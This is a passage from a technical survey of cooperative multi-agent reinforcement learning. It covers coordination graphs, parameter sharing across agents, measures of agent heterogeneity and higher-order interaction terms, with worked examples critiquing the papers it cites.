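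The order in which agents decide also matters. If agents 1 and 3 decide first without seeing each other's actions, and agent 2 then replies to both, the team can stay at 1.2. The rule therefore requires whichever of agents 1 and 3 decides second to see the other's action, even though they have no edge between them, because both share an edge with agent 2, who decides later.

This is variable elimination in another form. In the earlier ring of four agents, agent 4's best reply depended on agents 1 and 3, and agent 3's on agents 1 and 2, which are exactly the links the rule requires. The computation grows the same way, since an agent that sees w actions has to learn mʷ replies in every state. But the team does this work during training, and at run time the agents only need to pass on their choices.

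The guarantee assumes that agents see the full state and that individual and pairwise terms represent the Q-function exactly, so it does not cover truncation error. In one-step games that met these conditions, teams with the required links found the best joint action, as did teams in which every agent saw all earlier choices. Teams without links often got stuck on a worse one.

The benefit was smaller in more realistic tasks. For nine traffic lights on a 3-by-3 road grid, links improved results marginally and sped up learning. On MMM2, Ding and colleagues drew a coordination graph by hand and added the matching links to QMIX. This version beat plain QMIX over ten runs, while QMIX with all possible links did worse, probably because it needed more data.

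DCG did worse with the same hand-drawn graph than with all pairs. Ding and colleagues attribute this to max-plus, which they believe becomes less accurate as edges are removed. This seems to conflict with other findings that max-plus is exact on trees and performs worst on dense graphs. A simpler explanation is that the hand-drawn graph left out pairs that DCG needed, as the line and the star did for the hunters.

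## 2020 to 2026: when agents can share one model

Factorized Q-learning and Deep Coordination Graphs (DCG) both use one model for all agents. In the hunting task, the versions of DCG without shared weights learned far too slowly. But sharing a model is itself an approximation, and it can fail even when pairwise terms fit the task exactly. How much sharing hurts performance depends on whether the agents are truly alike, are alike but need different roles, or have different abilities or goals.

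### What sharing assumes

Let xᵢ stand for the information that agent i's terms receive, such as its own state or history. The agents are homogeneous if the approximate Q-function has the form

Q(s, **a**) ≈ Σ f(xᵢ, aᵢ) + Σ over pairs of g(xᵢ, aᵢ; xⱼ, aⱼ)

with one function f for every agent and one function g for every pair. The output of g must not depend on which agent comes first, which DCG ensures by averaging both orders. Only the inputs can then make two agents' terms differ. If all pairs have an edge and two agents swap both their inputs and their actions, the total stays the same. If two agents have the same input, they also have the same individual value for each action.

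Without sharing, n agents need n individual functions and n(n − 1)/2 pairwise functions. With sharing, they need one of each. A designer can also sort the agents into G groups, with one individual function for each group and one pairwise function for each pair of groups, counting a group paired with itself. That makes G individual and G(G + 1)/2 pairwise functions. For 30 agents with all pairs linked:

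| Arrangement | Individual functions | Pairwise functions | Pairs that train each pairwise function |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 30 | 435 | 1 |
| 15 groups of two | 15 | 120 | 1 or 4 |
| Three groups of ten | 3 | 6 | 45 or 100 |
| One model | 1 | 1 | 435 |

At every training step, the algorithm adds up the corrections from all the places where g appears, so each pair's experience trains the estimates for all pairs. If the team has a single reward, each step still produces only one error, so sharing reduces the number of unknowns to estimate without adding measurements. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) similarly describes shared layers as lowering the effective number of parameters, which reduces the data needed by a constant factor.

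### Less noise, more bias

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, derived a bound that contains both the benefit and the cost. They study a weighted sum of individual terms. With N samples per agent, the error from limited data shrinks roughly as 1/√N if each agent has its own function, and as 1/√(nN) if all n agents share one. Nine agents that share would thus cut this part of the bound to about a third. In return, sharing adds a bias, which is the average size of

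Σ wᵢ (Qᵢ − Q̄)

where Qᵢ is agent i's own optimal function, Q̄ is the best shared function and wᵢ is the agent's weight in the sum. The bias is zero if all the Qᵢ are the same. Otherwise, more data will not remove it.

Sharing can help even dissimilar agents early in training but hurt them later, when each has more data of its own. Suppose ten agents each try an action 25 times and the rewards have a variance of 100. If each agent averages only its own rewards, the mean squared error is 100/25 = 4. Averaging all 250 rewards reduces the error from noise to 0.4 but adds error because it ignores how each agent differs from the team's average. Sharing gives the smaller total error if the agents' true values have a variance below 3.6. With 2,500 tries per agent, that limit falls to 0.036.

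### Agents that are truly alike

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*, define a class of tasks in which sharing a policy should not reduce performance. In these tasks, all agents have the same possible actions and local states. If the agents trade places, their rewards and next states trade places too, and nothing else changes. Each agent also sees the full state from its own point of view, for example as distances from itself to everything else. According to their theorem, the best policy shared by all agents is then as good as the best joint policy. In their example, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks. Since the agents stand in different places, a single policy can send each to a different landmark.

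However, the theorem needs another condition, because interchangeable agents can safely share a policy only if those that must act differently have different inputs. The proof swaps two agents and relies on an optimal policy in which they also swap behaviour. If both are in the same local state, the swap changes nothing, so the proof would require them to behave identically. Suppose two agents in the same state earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. This game fits the published definition, but agents that choose separately with a shared policy succeed at most half the time.

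### Identical agents with different roles

The five drones from the previous section, exactly two of which must climb, have nothing to tell them apart. If each climbs with the same probability p, exactly two climb with probability

10p²(1 − p)³

because there are ten ways to pick two drones out of five. No p does better than the 0.4 in that example, which gives a success rate of 0.3456. Greedy choices from a shared individual term do even worse. All five drones have the same values, so unless the two actions tie, either every drone climbs or none does.

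Gupta and colleagues attribute the failure to the drones choosing independently, and use the example to motivate policies that model links between actions. But their formula also assumes that all five drones use the same probability. If two drones climb with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, the choices are still independent and the team always succeeds.

The usual way to allow this is to give each agent an identity input, a list with a 1 in the agent's own position and 0 elsewhere, so drone 3 receives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The shared function f can then give climbing a higher value for drones 1 and 2 than for the others.

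The identity input lets the drones take different roles, but they still have to settle on those roles during learning. When all five climb with probability 0.4, no drone can raise the success rate by changing only its own probability. But if one drone raises its probability to 0.5 and another lowers its own to 0.3, the success rate rises from 0.3456 to 0.3492. Small random differences between the drones can therefore grow into fixed roles, but only if the model can tell the drones apart.

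The joint search from the previous section solves the problem without agent identities, because even when a Q-function treats all agents alike, its highest-valued joint action can assign them different actions.

### An exponential loss

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that has become the standard example of how sharing a policy can fail. An even number of agents, n, each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or the other way round, and 0 otherwise. If every agent chooses 1 with the same probability p, each of the two winning joint actions has probability pⁿᐟ²(1 − p)ⁿᐟ². This is highest at p = ½, where it equals 1/2ⁿ, so a shared policy can reach at most 2/2ⁿ of the optimum.

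With two agents, this is the game in which the actions must differ, and a joint search over a shared pairwise term solves it. With more agents, this search is no longer enough, because the reward depends on which half each agent is in. If the agents have identical inputs, a shared sum gives the same value to every joint action with the same number of 1s. With four agents, six joint actions have two 1s, and only two of them win. The table lists the calculated success rates, assuming that the search picks at random among tied joint actions.

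| Agents | Shared policy, separate choices | Shared terms, joint search | Identity inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 33% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 100% |

Pairwise terms that take agent identities as input are enough to find a winning joint action for any n. Each term only has to be higher when two agents in the same half choose the same action, or when two agents in different halves choose different actions.

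These losses come from treating agents as interchangeable, however many agents interact at once. Suppose agent 1 adds 1 to the reward by choosing 1, and agent 2 adds 1 by choosing 0. This reward has only individual parts, so terms for larger groups would not help, but two agents with the same input and the same policy earn an average of 1 out of 2. The odd-number reward for three agents is a pure three-way interaction, which pairwise terms could not represent even if each agent had its own model. A shared policy can still earn the full reward, because the team wins if all three agents choose 1.

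### Interference between agents

With an identity input, one shared model can in principle represent a different function for each agent, so the agents need not be homogeneous. *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sung, 2023) cites a proof that policies with such inputs can converge to optimal ones. But it also points out that little of the network depends on the agent, because the identity only adds one vector to the first hidden layer and all later weights are the same for every agent.

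Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, tested whether this is enough in practice. Their agents had to move to a landmark of their own colour but could not see any agent's colour. With ten agents, a shared network with identity inputs did much worse than separate networks once there were three colours. Enlarging the shared network in proportion to the number of colours did not solve the problem. Christianos and colleagues concluded that the network was large enough but that the agents interfered with one another, because a correction that helps one agent changes weights that another relies on.

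They also tried one network for each group of similar agents. The next table gives the highest average return in some of their tasks. Returns in the colour task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Separate networks | One per group | One network | One network with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −180 | −612 | −221 |
| 30 agents, 5 colours, uneven groups | −388 | −379 | −1,339 | −722 |
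| Warehouse, 4 robots of 2 types | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots of 2 types | 0.3 | 32.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 |
| StarCraft map MMM2, 10 units of 3 types | 72 | 179 | 129 | 168 |

Separate networks did well in the colour task, where agents receive a reward signal all the time. In the warehouse, a robot is rewarded only for delivering a requested shelf of the right colour, and with 16 robots the separate networks learned almost nothing. Sharing a network let robots learn from each other's rare successes. Even on MMM2, where a medical unit must heal its teammates while the others shoot, a single network that wasn't given agent identities beat separate ones. Different abilities are therefore not enough reason to use separate networks.

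The groups are chosen before training. Agents act at random while a network learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. The network receives the agent's number only as a short vector, so this vector has to capture how the agent differs from the rest. A standard clustering method then groups agents with similar vectors. In these tests it recovered the true types. Choosing too many groups did little harm, but choosing too few lowered returns. The method cannot separate agents that have the same abilities and rewards but need different roles, so it would put all five drones in one group. Christianos and colleagues leave this case to future work.

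The choice of whether to share a model also arises when training teams of language models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for this training, can train one model for all roles, a separate model for each role, or a shared model for each group of related roles. Separate models encourage specialisation but take more memory and computation.

### Evidence from value-based methods

Christianos and colleagues trained policies, so their results apply only indirectly to Q-functions. Hu and colleagues compared sharing arrangements for VDN, with eight runs per setting. The table gives the reward each version gained after the versions began to differ.

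| Task | Separate | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 142.9 | 176.4 | 198.0 |
| Double Spread-4 | 192.4 | 91.3 | 5.3 |
| Two Marines | 11.1 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Four Marines against four Zealots | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| Four different units against five Zealots | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Full sharing did best on Simple Spread, the landmark task that Chen and colleagues give as an example of homogeneity. Unit type did not reliably predict the other results. Four identical Marines did worst with full sharing. In another test, four different units facing three Zealots scored 19.8 with sharing and 19.6 without.

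How differently the agents behaved was a better guide to whether sharing would help. Hu and colleagues compared how often two agents took each action and found that sharing tended to hurt performance where these frequencies differed most. They recommend separate models in such tasks. But they measured the frequencies on a VDN team without sharing, so following this advice requires training an unshared team first. Their tests also included no pairwise terms. For those, the main evidence in favour of sharing is still the hunting task, where all hunters had the same abilities.

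### Giving up sharing

Agents with different sets of actions or observations cannot use the same network without some adjustment, such as filling the missing entries with zeros. A shared policy can also perform very poorly when agents differ. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two groups of physically different agents, where the loss from sharing a policy grows exponentially with the number of agents, as in the game of Kuba and colleagues.

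Kuba and colleagues also tested sharing on simulated robots whose joints they divided among two or six agents. Their policy-training method learned worse final policies when the agents shared weights, and the gap was larger with six agents. They take this as support for their proposition. But a robot's joints serve different functions, so the result may have more to do with differences between the agents than with the symmetry in Kuba and colleagues' game. Two tasks are also too few to show how the gap grows with team size.

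Separate models do not guarantee that agents will find different roles. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give this example:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 2 | −1 |

If an agent's partner chooses 0 with probability q, the agent earns 2 − 2q on average by choosing 0 and 3q − 1 by choosing 1. When q is above 0.6, both agents prefer 1. If they both switch at once, they earn −1, the worst outcome. Zhong and colleagues therefore update agents one after another. Once agent 1 has switched to 1, agent 2's best choice is 0, and the team earns 2.

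With this scheme and no sharing, their methods matched or beat the win rates of rival methods on StarCraft maps with mostly similar units. On other benchmarks, their lead over existing methods grew as the agents became more different. The StarCraft comparison used win rates at the end of training, so sharing a model could still speed up learning at the start.

### Sharing part of a network

Several methods keep a single network but let agents use it differently. Kim and Sung remove a different random set of neurons for each agent, so any two agents have only some weights in common. The fraction of neurons removed controls this overlap, and the method adds no trainable weights. In support of random removal, Kim and Sung cite an image classifier that lost only 1% in performance after 98% of its weights were removed at random. When added to QMIX and to a policy-training method, their approach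 learned faster and performed better than other ways of sharing. In *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) assign a different part of one network to each type of agent, also without extra weights.

*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) represents a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, scaled by a number called a singular value. All agents share the columns and rows, but each agent learns its own mask over the singular values. For a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, each agent needs 64 extra numbers, compared with 4,096 for a separate layer. Prism performed about as well as its rivals with fewer resources, both in tasks with similar agents and on robots whose joints differ.

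### Measuring how agents differ

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in December 2025, replace the loose notion of "different agents" with five definitions. Two agents can differ in:

- what they observe in the same state
- how their own state responds to what happens, for example because one has a lower top speed
- how they affect the rest of the environment, for example by pushing objects away or pulling them closer
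- their rewards
- how they act on the same observation

The fifth difference is a product of learning, while the others belong to the task. For each type, a function F describes the agent, and the distance between agents i and j is

dᵢⱼ = ∫ D[Fᵢ(·|x), Fⱼ(·|x)] p(x) dx

Here D measures how far apart the two agents' outputs are for the same input x, and p(x) is how often x occurs. If one robot moves one cell further than another whenever it drives, and half of the recorded steps involve driving, the distance is 0.5. Since these functions are usually unknown, Hu and colleagues train a network to predict each agent's outcomes and compare the summaries it learns. In a test with two groups of two agents, distances were much smaller within groups than between them.

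The training method, HetDPS, recomputes a combined distance at regular intervals and regroups the agents. It then matches new groups to old ones so that agents can keep using trained weights. With the same settings throughout, HetDPS came first or close to first on all four colour-matching tasks and all eight StarCraft maps. The groups did not follow unit types on the easier StarCraft map MMM, but largely did on the harder MMM2. On maps with only one type of unit, the measured distances sometimes showed agents dividing into roles.

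This last result suggests that regrouping can follow roles that emerge during training, which a fixed grouping based on random behaviour cannot do. But regrouping does not create the initial differences between agents. Five identical drones with identical inputs have a distance of zero for all the task-based types, so the measure provides no basis for splitting them. HetDPS also trained at only 71% of the speed of full sharing, compared with 95% for entirely separate networks, so its advantage comes from using experience better rather than from computing less. Because it compares every pair of agents, the computation needed to measure distances grows with the square of the team's size, which makes HetDPS least practical in the very large teams that gain most from sharing.

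## 2021 to 2026: adding interactions among three or more agents

The most direct way to include a three-agent effect that pairwise terms leave out is to add a term for those three agents. Coordination graphs allowed this from the start, but most later methods stopped at pairs because larger terms require more data and slow the search for the best joint action. Since 2021, researchers have looked for ways to include larger interactions with less data or computation, and some have argued that pairs are not enough. Many of their experiments also change something else, such as what the agents know when they act.

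### Three-way hyperedges

A hyperedge links three or more agents and carries a term in all their actions. With three-way hyperedges, the approximation in a given state becomes

Q(**a**) ≈ Σ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ over pairs of fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ over groups of three of fᵢⱼₖ(aᵢ, aⱼ, aₖ)

One hyperedge can represent the odd-number reward, or a door that opens only when three agents push. But if nobody knows which agents interact, every group is a candidate, and 30 agents form 4,060 groups of three, compared with 435 pairs.

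Larger groups also slow down max-plus. A message from a three-way hyperedge gives the best total for each action of one agent over all actions of the other two. With m actions per agent, computing it takes m³ sums instead of the m² needed for a pairwise edge. For ten agents with five actions each, one round over all 120 groups of three takes 45,000 sums, compared with 2,250 for all pairs. Variable elimination is less sensitive to group size because its running time depends on which agents share a term. A hyperedge does not increase the induced width if its three agents already had edges between them.

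Tavakoli, Fatemi and Kormushev (2021), in *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices*, used hyperedges for a single agent whose action has several components. In an Atari game, for example, an action combines one of 3 horizontal directions, one of 3 vertical directions and the choice of whether to fire, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible actions. A network with every possible hyperedge has 8 individual, 21 pairwise and 18 three-way outputs, so it uses 47 outputs to represent 18 values. Any benefit must therefore come from generalisation, such as applying what the agent learns about firing in one direction to the others.

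Tavakoli and colleagues found the approach effective on prediction problems, Atari games and simulated physical control. There is only one decision-maker, so adding a hyperedge doesn't change what anyone knows or who decides. This makes the effect of interaction order easier to isolate than in most team tasks, but the setting doesn't involve coordinating separate agents.

### Low-rank tensors

In a given state, the joint Q-function is a table with one axis for each agent, which mathematicians call a tensor. *Tesseract* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2021) approximates this table by a sum of K products:

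Q(**a**) ≈ Σ for k = 1 to K of u₁ₖ(a₁) × u₂ₖ(a₂) × … × uₙₖ(aₙ)

For ten agents with five actions each, K = 8 requires 400 numbers, while the full table has nearly ten million. Each product involves every agent, so the approximation can contain interactions of any order. The number of products, K, limits which rewards it can represent, and the K a reward needs has little to do with the order of its interactions. The table below gives the smallest K that exactly represents each of several rewards for ten agents who each choose 0 or 1.

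| Reward | Order | Products needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent adds 1 by choosing 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 if all ten choose 1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 if an odd number choose 1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 if exactly one chooses 1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10 |

A plain sum over agents, the easiest case for individual terms, needs as many products as there are agents to represent exactly. Two products can approximate it arbitrarily closely, but only with very large weights that almost cancel. Low-rank tensors therefore suit tasks where all agents must act together better than tasks where agents contribute separately.

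The search for the greedy joint action remains hard, since the products can favour different actions. Mahajan and colleagues use the low-rank table to train policies, so the agents need no joint search at run time. They report that their methods learned from fewer samples, as their theory predicted. Such a method differs from Q-learning in how the agents choose actions, so a comparison between the two varies that as well as the order of the interactions. The baseline of Böhmer and colleagues, which had the same sum-of-products form but did search for joint actions, learned slowly at best.

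### Mixing individual terms

Another approach keeps one individual term for each agent, as QMIX does, and makes the mixing function easier to interpret. NA²Q, which Liu, Zhu and Chen introduced in 2023, writes the joint value as

Q ≈ f₀ + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ over pairs of αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) + … + α₁…ₙ f₁…ₙ(Q₁, …, Qₙ)

Here Qᵢ is agent i's individual term for its chosen action, each f is a small learned function, and the weights α show how much each group of agents contributes. For ten agents, the full expansion has 1,023 groups, compared with 55 if it stops at pairs, so in practice NA²Q keeps only the low-order terms.

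Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, avoid listing the groups by using continued fractions. Their method, QCoFr, first forms several weighted sums of the individual terms, zₖ = Σ wₖᵢQᵢ. It then nests these sums in fractions, which Xu and colleagues call ladders:

- depth 1: 1/z₁
- depth 2: 1/(z₁ + 1/z₂)
- depth 3: 1/(z₁ + 1/(z₂ + 1/z₃))

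The joint value is a weighted sum of several ladders. With n agents, a ladder of depth d has dn weights, so ten agents and a depth of six need only 60. But these weights determine the coefficients of all the products in the ladder, so one ladder cannot give every group of agents an arbitrary effect. Xu and colleagues rely on a theorem that combinations of enough ladders can approximate any continuous function.

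To see where the products come from, multiply the top and bottom of the depth-2 ladder by z₂ and expand the result as a power series:

1/(z₁ + 1/z₂) = z₂/(1 + z₁z₂) = z₂ − z₁z₂² + z₁²z₂³ − …

The series is valid when z₁z₂ lies between −1 and 1. If z₁ = Q₁ and z₂ = Q₂ + Q₃, its second part is

−z₁z₂² = −Q₁Q₂² − 2Q₁Q₂Q₃ − Q₁Q₃²

so a ladder of depth two already contains a product of three agents' terms.

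Xu and colleagues state that the depth sets the highest order of interaction. The example contradicts this, because the fraction's expansion has infinitely many powers and includes interactions among three agents at depth two. Their proof also treats Q as a single number and replaces it with 1/z. The resulting expansion in powers of 1/Q doesn't show how many agents' terms are multiplied together. Depth is better understood as a measure of how flexible the mixing function is.

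### Two meanings of order

Xu and colleagues define order as the number of individual terms multiplied together, which is different from the number of agents whose actions must be known together. For example, Q₁³ has three factors but depends on only one agent's action. Conversely, a ladder of depth one can contain a three-way interaction, as in the joint value 1/(Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃) when each of the three agents has a term of 1 for action 0 and 2 for action 1.

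| Agents choosing 1 | Joint value | Joint actions | Sign in the parity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | + |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 | − |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3 | + |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1 | − |

The signed total is 1/3 − 3/4 + 3/5 − 1/6 = 1/60. Any sum of individual and pairwise terms would give zero, so this value has a three-way part.

A mixer can also contain products of three terms and still be unable to represent a particular three-agent effect. QCoFr is meant to satisfy individual-global-max, which methods usually ensure with a monotonic mixer like QMIX's. A monotonic mixer cannot represent the odd-number reward, whatever products it contains, because each agent's best action under that reward depends on what the others do.

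QCoFr enforces the condition more weakly than a monotonic mixer does. Each level computes 1/max(|z|, δ), where δ is a small positive constant, so its output is always positive but can still fall when an individual term rises. If the weights and individual terms are positive, 1/z₁ shrinks as the terms grow, so agents that each pick their highest term would choose the lowest joint value. The condition holds only if training keeps the terms in a suitable range, such as below zero when the weights are positive. In a test on three StarCraft maps, relaxing the constraint left performance the same or slightly better.

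### Testing QCoFr

Xu and colleagues compared QCoFr with nine other methods, including VDN, QMIX and NA²Q, with five runs for each. In two small foraging tasks, where agents must combine their strength to collect some of the food, QCoFr performed about as well as the best method. It did best on almost all of six StarCraft maps, particularly the hardest ones, and on three maps with random starting positions and unit types.

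QCoFr also differs from most of these methods in the information it uses to weight the ladders. It compresses each agent's history into a short, noisy summary that helps predict the agent's best action, and combines these summaries with the full state. Even with a depth of one, QCoFr outperformed QMIX, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the summaries. Several further tests bear more directly on interactions:

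| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Depth 2 against depth 1, on maps with two and three agents | Depth 2 clearly better |
| Increasing depth, on a map with six agents | Best at depth 6, then worse |
| Ladders over all agents against one ladder for each agent, both without summaries | Ladders over all agents better |
| QCoFr against NA²Q with the same summaries, on three very hard maps | QCoFr better |

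The gain from depth two on the map with only two agents cannot come from a three-agent effect. On the other maps, a deeper ladder is more flexible in general, and depth one already allows three-way interactions. The decline beyond depth six may reflect overfitting, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but a deeper ladder could also be harder to train.

When each agent has its own ladder, the mixer is a sum of functions that each depend on only one agent's term, so the third comparison tests a mixer with interactions against one without them. The comparison with NA²Q comes closest to testing pairs against larger groups because both methods receive the same summaries. But the two mixers use different kinds of functions, so interaction order may not be the only cause of the gap.

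Xu and colleagues also interpret the products' coefficients as the contributions of agents and groups. In one battle, a depth-2 model gave coefficients of 3.884 and 3.339 to two pairs that were firing at the same enemy, and 0.552 to a badly damaged agent that was retreating. In a deeper model, the largest coefficients mostly belonged to bigger groups. But these coefficients depend on where the zero of each individual term is set. If Qᵢ = 1 + xᵢ, the product Q₁Q₂Q₃ expands into a constant, three individual terms, three pairwise terms and x₁x₂x₃, so a large coefficient for a group of three does not establish that their joint effect is large.

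### Action-Graph Policies

In February 2026, Gupta and colleagues argued that both the value function and the way agents act can prevent coordination. In addition to their proof that pairs cannot represent parity, they gave an example in which the value function is exact but the agents still choose badly:

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 3 | −1 |
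| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | −1 | 2 |

Each agent's individual term is 0 for action 0 and 1 for action 1, and a pairwise term makes up the rest of the Q-value. If each agent maximises only its individual term, both choose action 1 and earn 2 instead of 3. This Q-function has only individual and pairwise terms, and a joint search over all of them would find the best joint action. The loss comes from ignoring the pairwise term at run time, so the example doesn't show that terms for three or more agents are needed.

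The Action-Graph Policies method creates a node for each action of each agent. A network computes a vector for each node from that agent's observation and the action. Attention layers then update each vector with a learned weighted average of all the vectors. The average of an agent's updated vectors becomes its "coordination context", which the agent uses together with its own history to choose an action. All the agents can therefore act at once without searching over joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 nodes, so each attention layer compares 2,500 ordered pairs of nodes.

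The main test has six agents. Each sees a private signal, which is a random number between 0 and 1. The team earns 1 if exactly the two agents with the highest signals act, and −1 otherwise. A second version has a penalty if two agents with similar signals both act.

| Method | Success in the plain version |
|---|---|
| QMIX | 23.2% |
| DCG | 45.0% |
| Action-Graph Policies | 95.7% |

All the other rival methods scored between QMIX and DCG. In the version with the penalty, Action-Graph Policies reached about 96%, while the rivals did worse than in the plain version. Gupta and colleagues summarise their results as success rates of 80–95%, against 10–25% for other methods, but the rivals reached 23–45% in the plain version.

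The largest difference in this test is in what the agents know. An agent that sees only its own signal must guess whether that signal is among the top two. If all the agents act when their signal exceeds ⅔, they succeed 32.9% of the time, which is the best any shared threshold can do. An agent that knows all six signals can check its rank, so it needs no terms for other agents' actions. The coordination context can supply this knowledge because it depends on every agent's observation.

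The game does not need interactions of order three to be solved, either. Write uᵢ for agent i's signal, and let aᵢ be 1 if the agent acts and 0 otherwise. The function

½ Σ uᵢaᵢ − (Σ aᵢ − 2)²

is highest when exactly the two agents with the highest signals act. A third agent would add at most ½ and cost 1. The square expands into individual and pairwise terms, and these terms have the same form for every agent and every pair. DCG can represent this function, and a search over the joint actions would then win every time. Its 45% must therefore come from difficulties in learning or searching. Gupta and colleagues attribute its lead over the 32.9% limit partly to chance, but that limit does not apply to agents that search together.

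The random signals also break the symmetry between the agents. If two agents have the same observations and history, the shared network gives them identical vectors and contexts, so they make the same greedy choice. With the method as described, the five identical drones would all climb or all stay down, unless their inputs also identified each drone.

Removing the attention between agents reduced performance to about the level of the independent methods. But this change removes both the information about other agents' signals and any dependence between their actions. Isolating the effect of order would require giving all the methods the same coordination context.

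The same problem affects the results on six tasks with continuous movement or communication, where Action-Graph Policies achieved the highest final returns. In one task, only the speaker knows the target and only the listener can move, so a context that includes the speaker's observation can give the listener the target directly. Hypergraph networks for path finding, also from February 2026, learn policies rather than Q-functions, so their results do not measure truncation error either.

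### When pairwise rewards lead to larger interactions

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues derived an error bound for Q-functions built from pairwise parts. They assume that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and that the reward is a sum over pairs. In the version for tables, the largest error is at most

β/(1 − γ) + ε/(1 − γ) + a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√N

where N is the number of samples, β is the structural error of the factorisation, and ε is the error from an imperfect max-plus search. Neural networks add another term for what they cannot represent.

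The structural error comes from computing each pair's target separately, as a task with two steps shows. In the first step, three agents each decide whether to prepare. In the second, agent 2 can help either agent 1 or agent 3, and the team earns 1 if agent 2 and the agent it helps are both prepared. Let xᵢ be 1 if agent i is prepared and 0 otherwise. The best reward in the second step is

x₂ × max(x₁, x₃) = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃

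Each reward in this task depends on one pair of agents, but the value of preparing includes a term that depends on all three, because agent 2 cannot help both of the others.

| Prepared agents | True value | Sum of the two pairs' best values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 only | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 only | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 only | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 2 |

Training the pairs separately overestimates the last case by 1. Before discounting, the best fit with individual and pairwise terms is off by only ⅛ for each combination of preparations, if all combinations are equally likely. Most of the error in the last case therefore comes from how the method computes its targets, and the bound does not isolate the effect of dropping terms for three or more agents.

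Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that β is zero if no agent belongs to more than one pair. They expect it to be small in their navigation test because collision penalties are weak compared with the rewards for reaching targets, but they do not measure it. The test also violates the assumption about rewards, because the team's coverage score uses the distance from each target to the nearest agent, which depends on all the agents. The method's good results with up to ten agents suggest that pairwise terms can still be useful when the assumption fails.

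The bound becomes very loose when applied to decisions. An error of β/(1 − γ) in the Q-function allows a total loss of up to 2β/(1 − γ)², which is 200β for γ = 0.9 and 20,000β for the γ = 0.99 used in the experiments.

### The data that larger terms need

Adding terms for three-way effects can make the estimates worse, even if those effects exist. Suppose the rewards have noise with variance σ² and a regression fits p independent parameters to N samples. When N is much larger than p, noise adds roughly σ²p/N to the mean squared error. The table gives this error for ten agents with five actions each in a single state, with σ² = 1. The parameter counts are smaller than the numbers of entries in the terms' tables because value can move between terms without changing the sum.

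| Highest order | Independent parameters | Noise error, 100,000 samples | Noise error, 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.0004 | 0.000004 |
| 2 | 761 | 0.0076 | 0.00008 |
| 3 | 8,441 | 0.0844 | 0.00084 |

With 100,000 samples, three-way terms are worth adding only if they reduce the truncation error by more than about 0.077. With 10 million, the threshold falls to 0.0008.

Sharing a model also weakens the case for leaving out three-way terms. If the agents are interchangeable and in the same state, one table can serve all 120 groups of three. Because the order of the agents does not matter, the table has only 35 different entries, compared with 15 for a shared pairwise table. The main remaining obstacle is the search, which sharing does not speed up. When agents are in many different states, a three-way model must also learn how the three agents' situations combine.

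### Teams of language models

*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, November 2026) kept pairwise effects and bounded the remaining effects in a different setting. A central program, the orchestrator, decides step by step which language model to call, what earlier output that model may read, and when to stop. Training changes the orchestrator's policy but not the language models.

Liu and Xiong calculate how much a new policy would gain from episodes recorded under the old one. Let ρₜ be the probability of decision t under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let cₜ = ρₜ − 1. For two decisions,

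ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂

If the new policy makes the first decision 20% more likely and the second 50% more likely, the sequence becomes 80% more likely, because the two changes and their product add up to 0.8 (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). Multiplying the total change by the final reward and averaging over the old policy's episodes gives the gain in expected reward. With more decisions, the sum also includes products of three or more changes. Standard training methods keep only the single changes, while Liu and Xiong's method, IAPO, also keeps the products of two.

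The products matter when two changes help only in combination. In one of Liu and Xiong's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and changing either agent's policy alone reduces the reward. Changing both policies increases the reward in the first version of the task but reduces it further in the second. A rule that uses only the separate effects cannot distinguish the two versions. Liu and Xiong prove that any such rule's expected loss, in at least one version, is at least half the gain available in the first.

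The error from leaving out products of three or more changes is at most

G × (e^β − 1 − β − β²/2)

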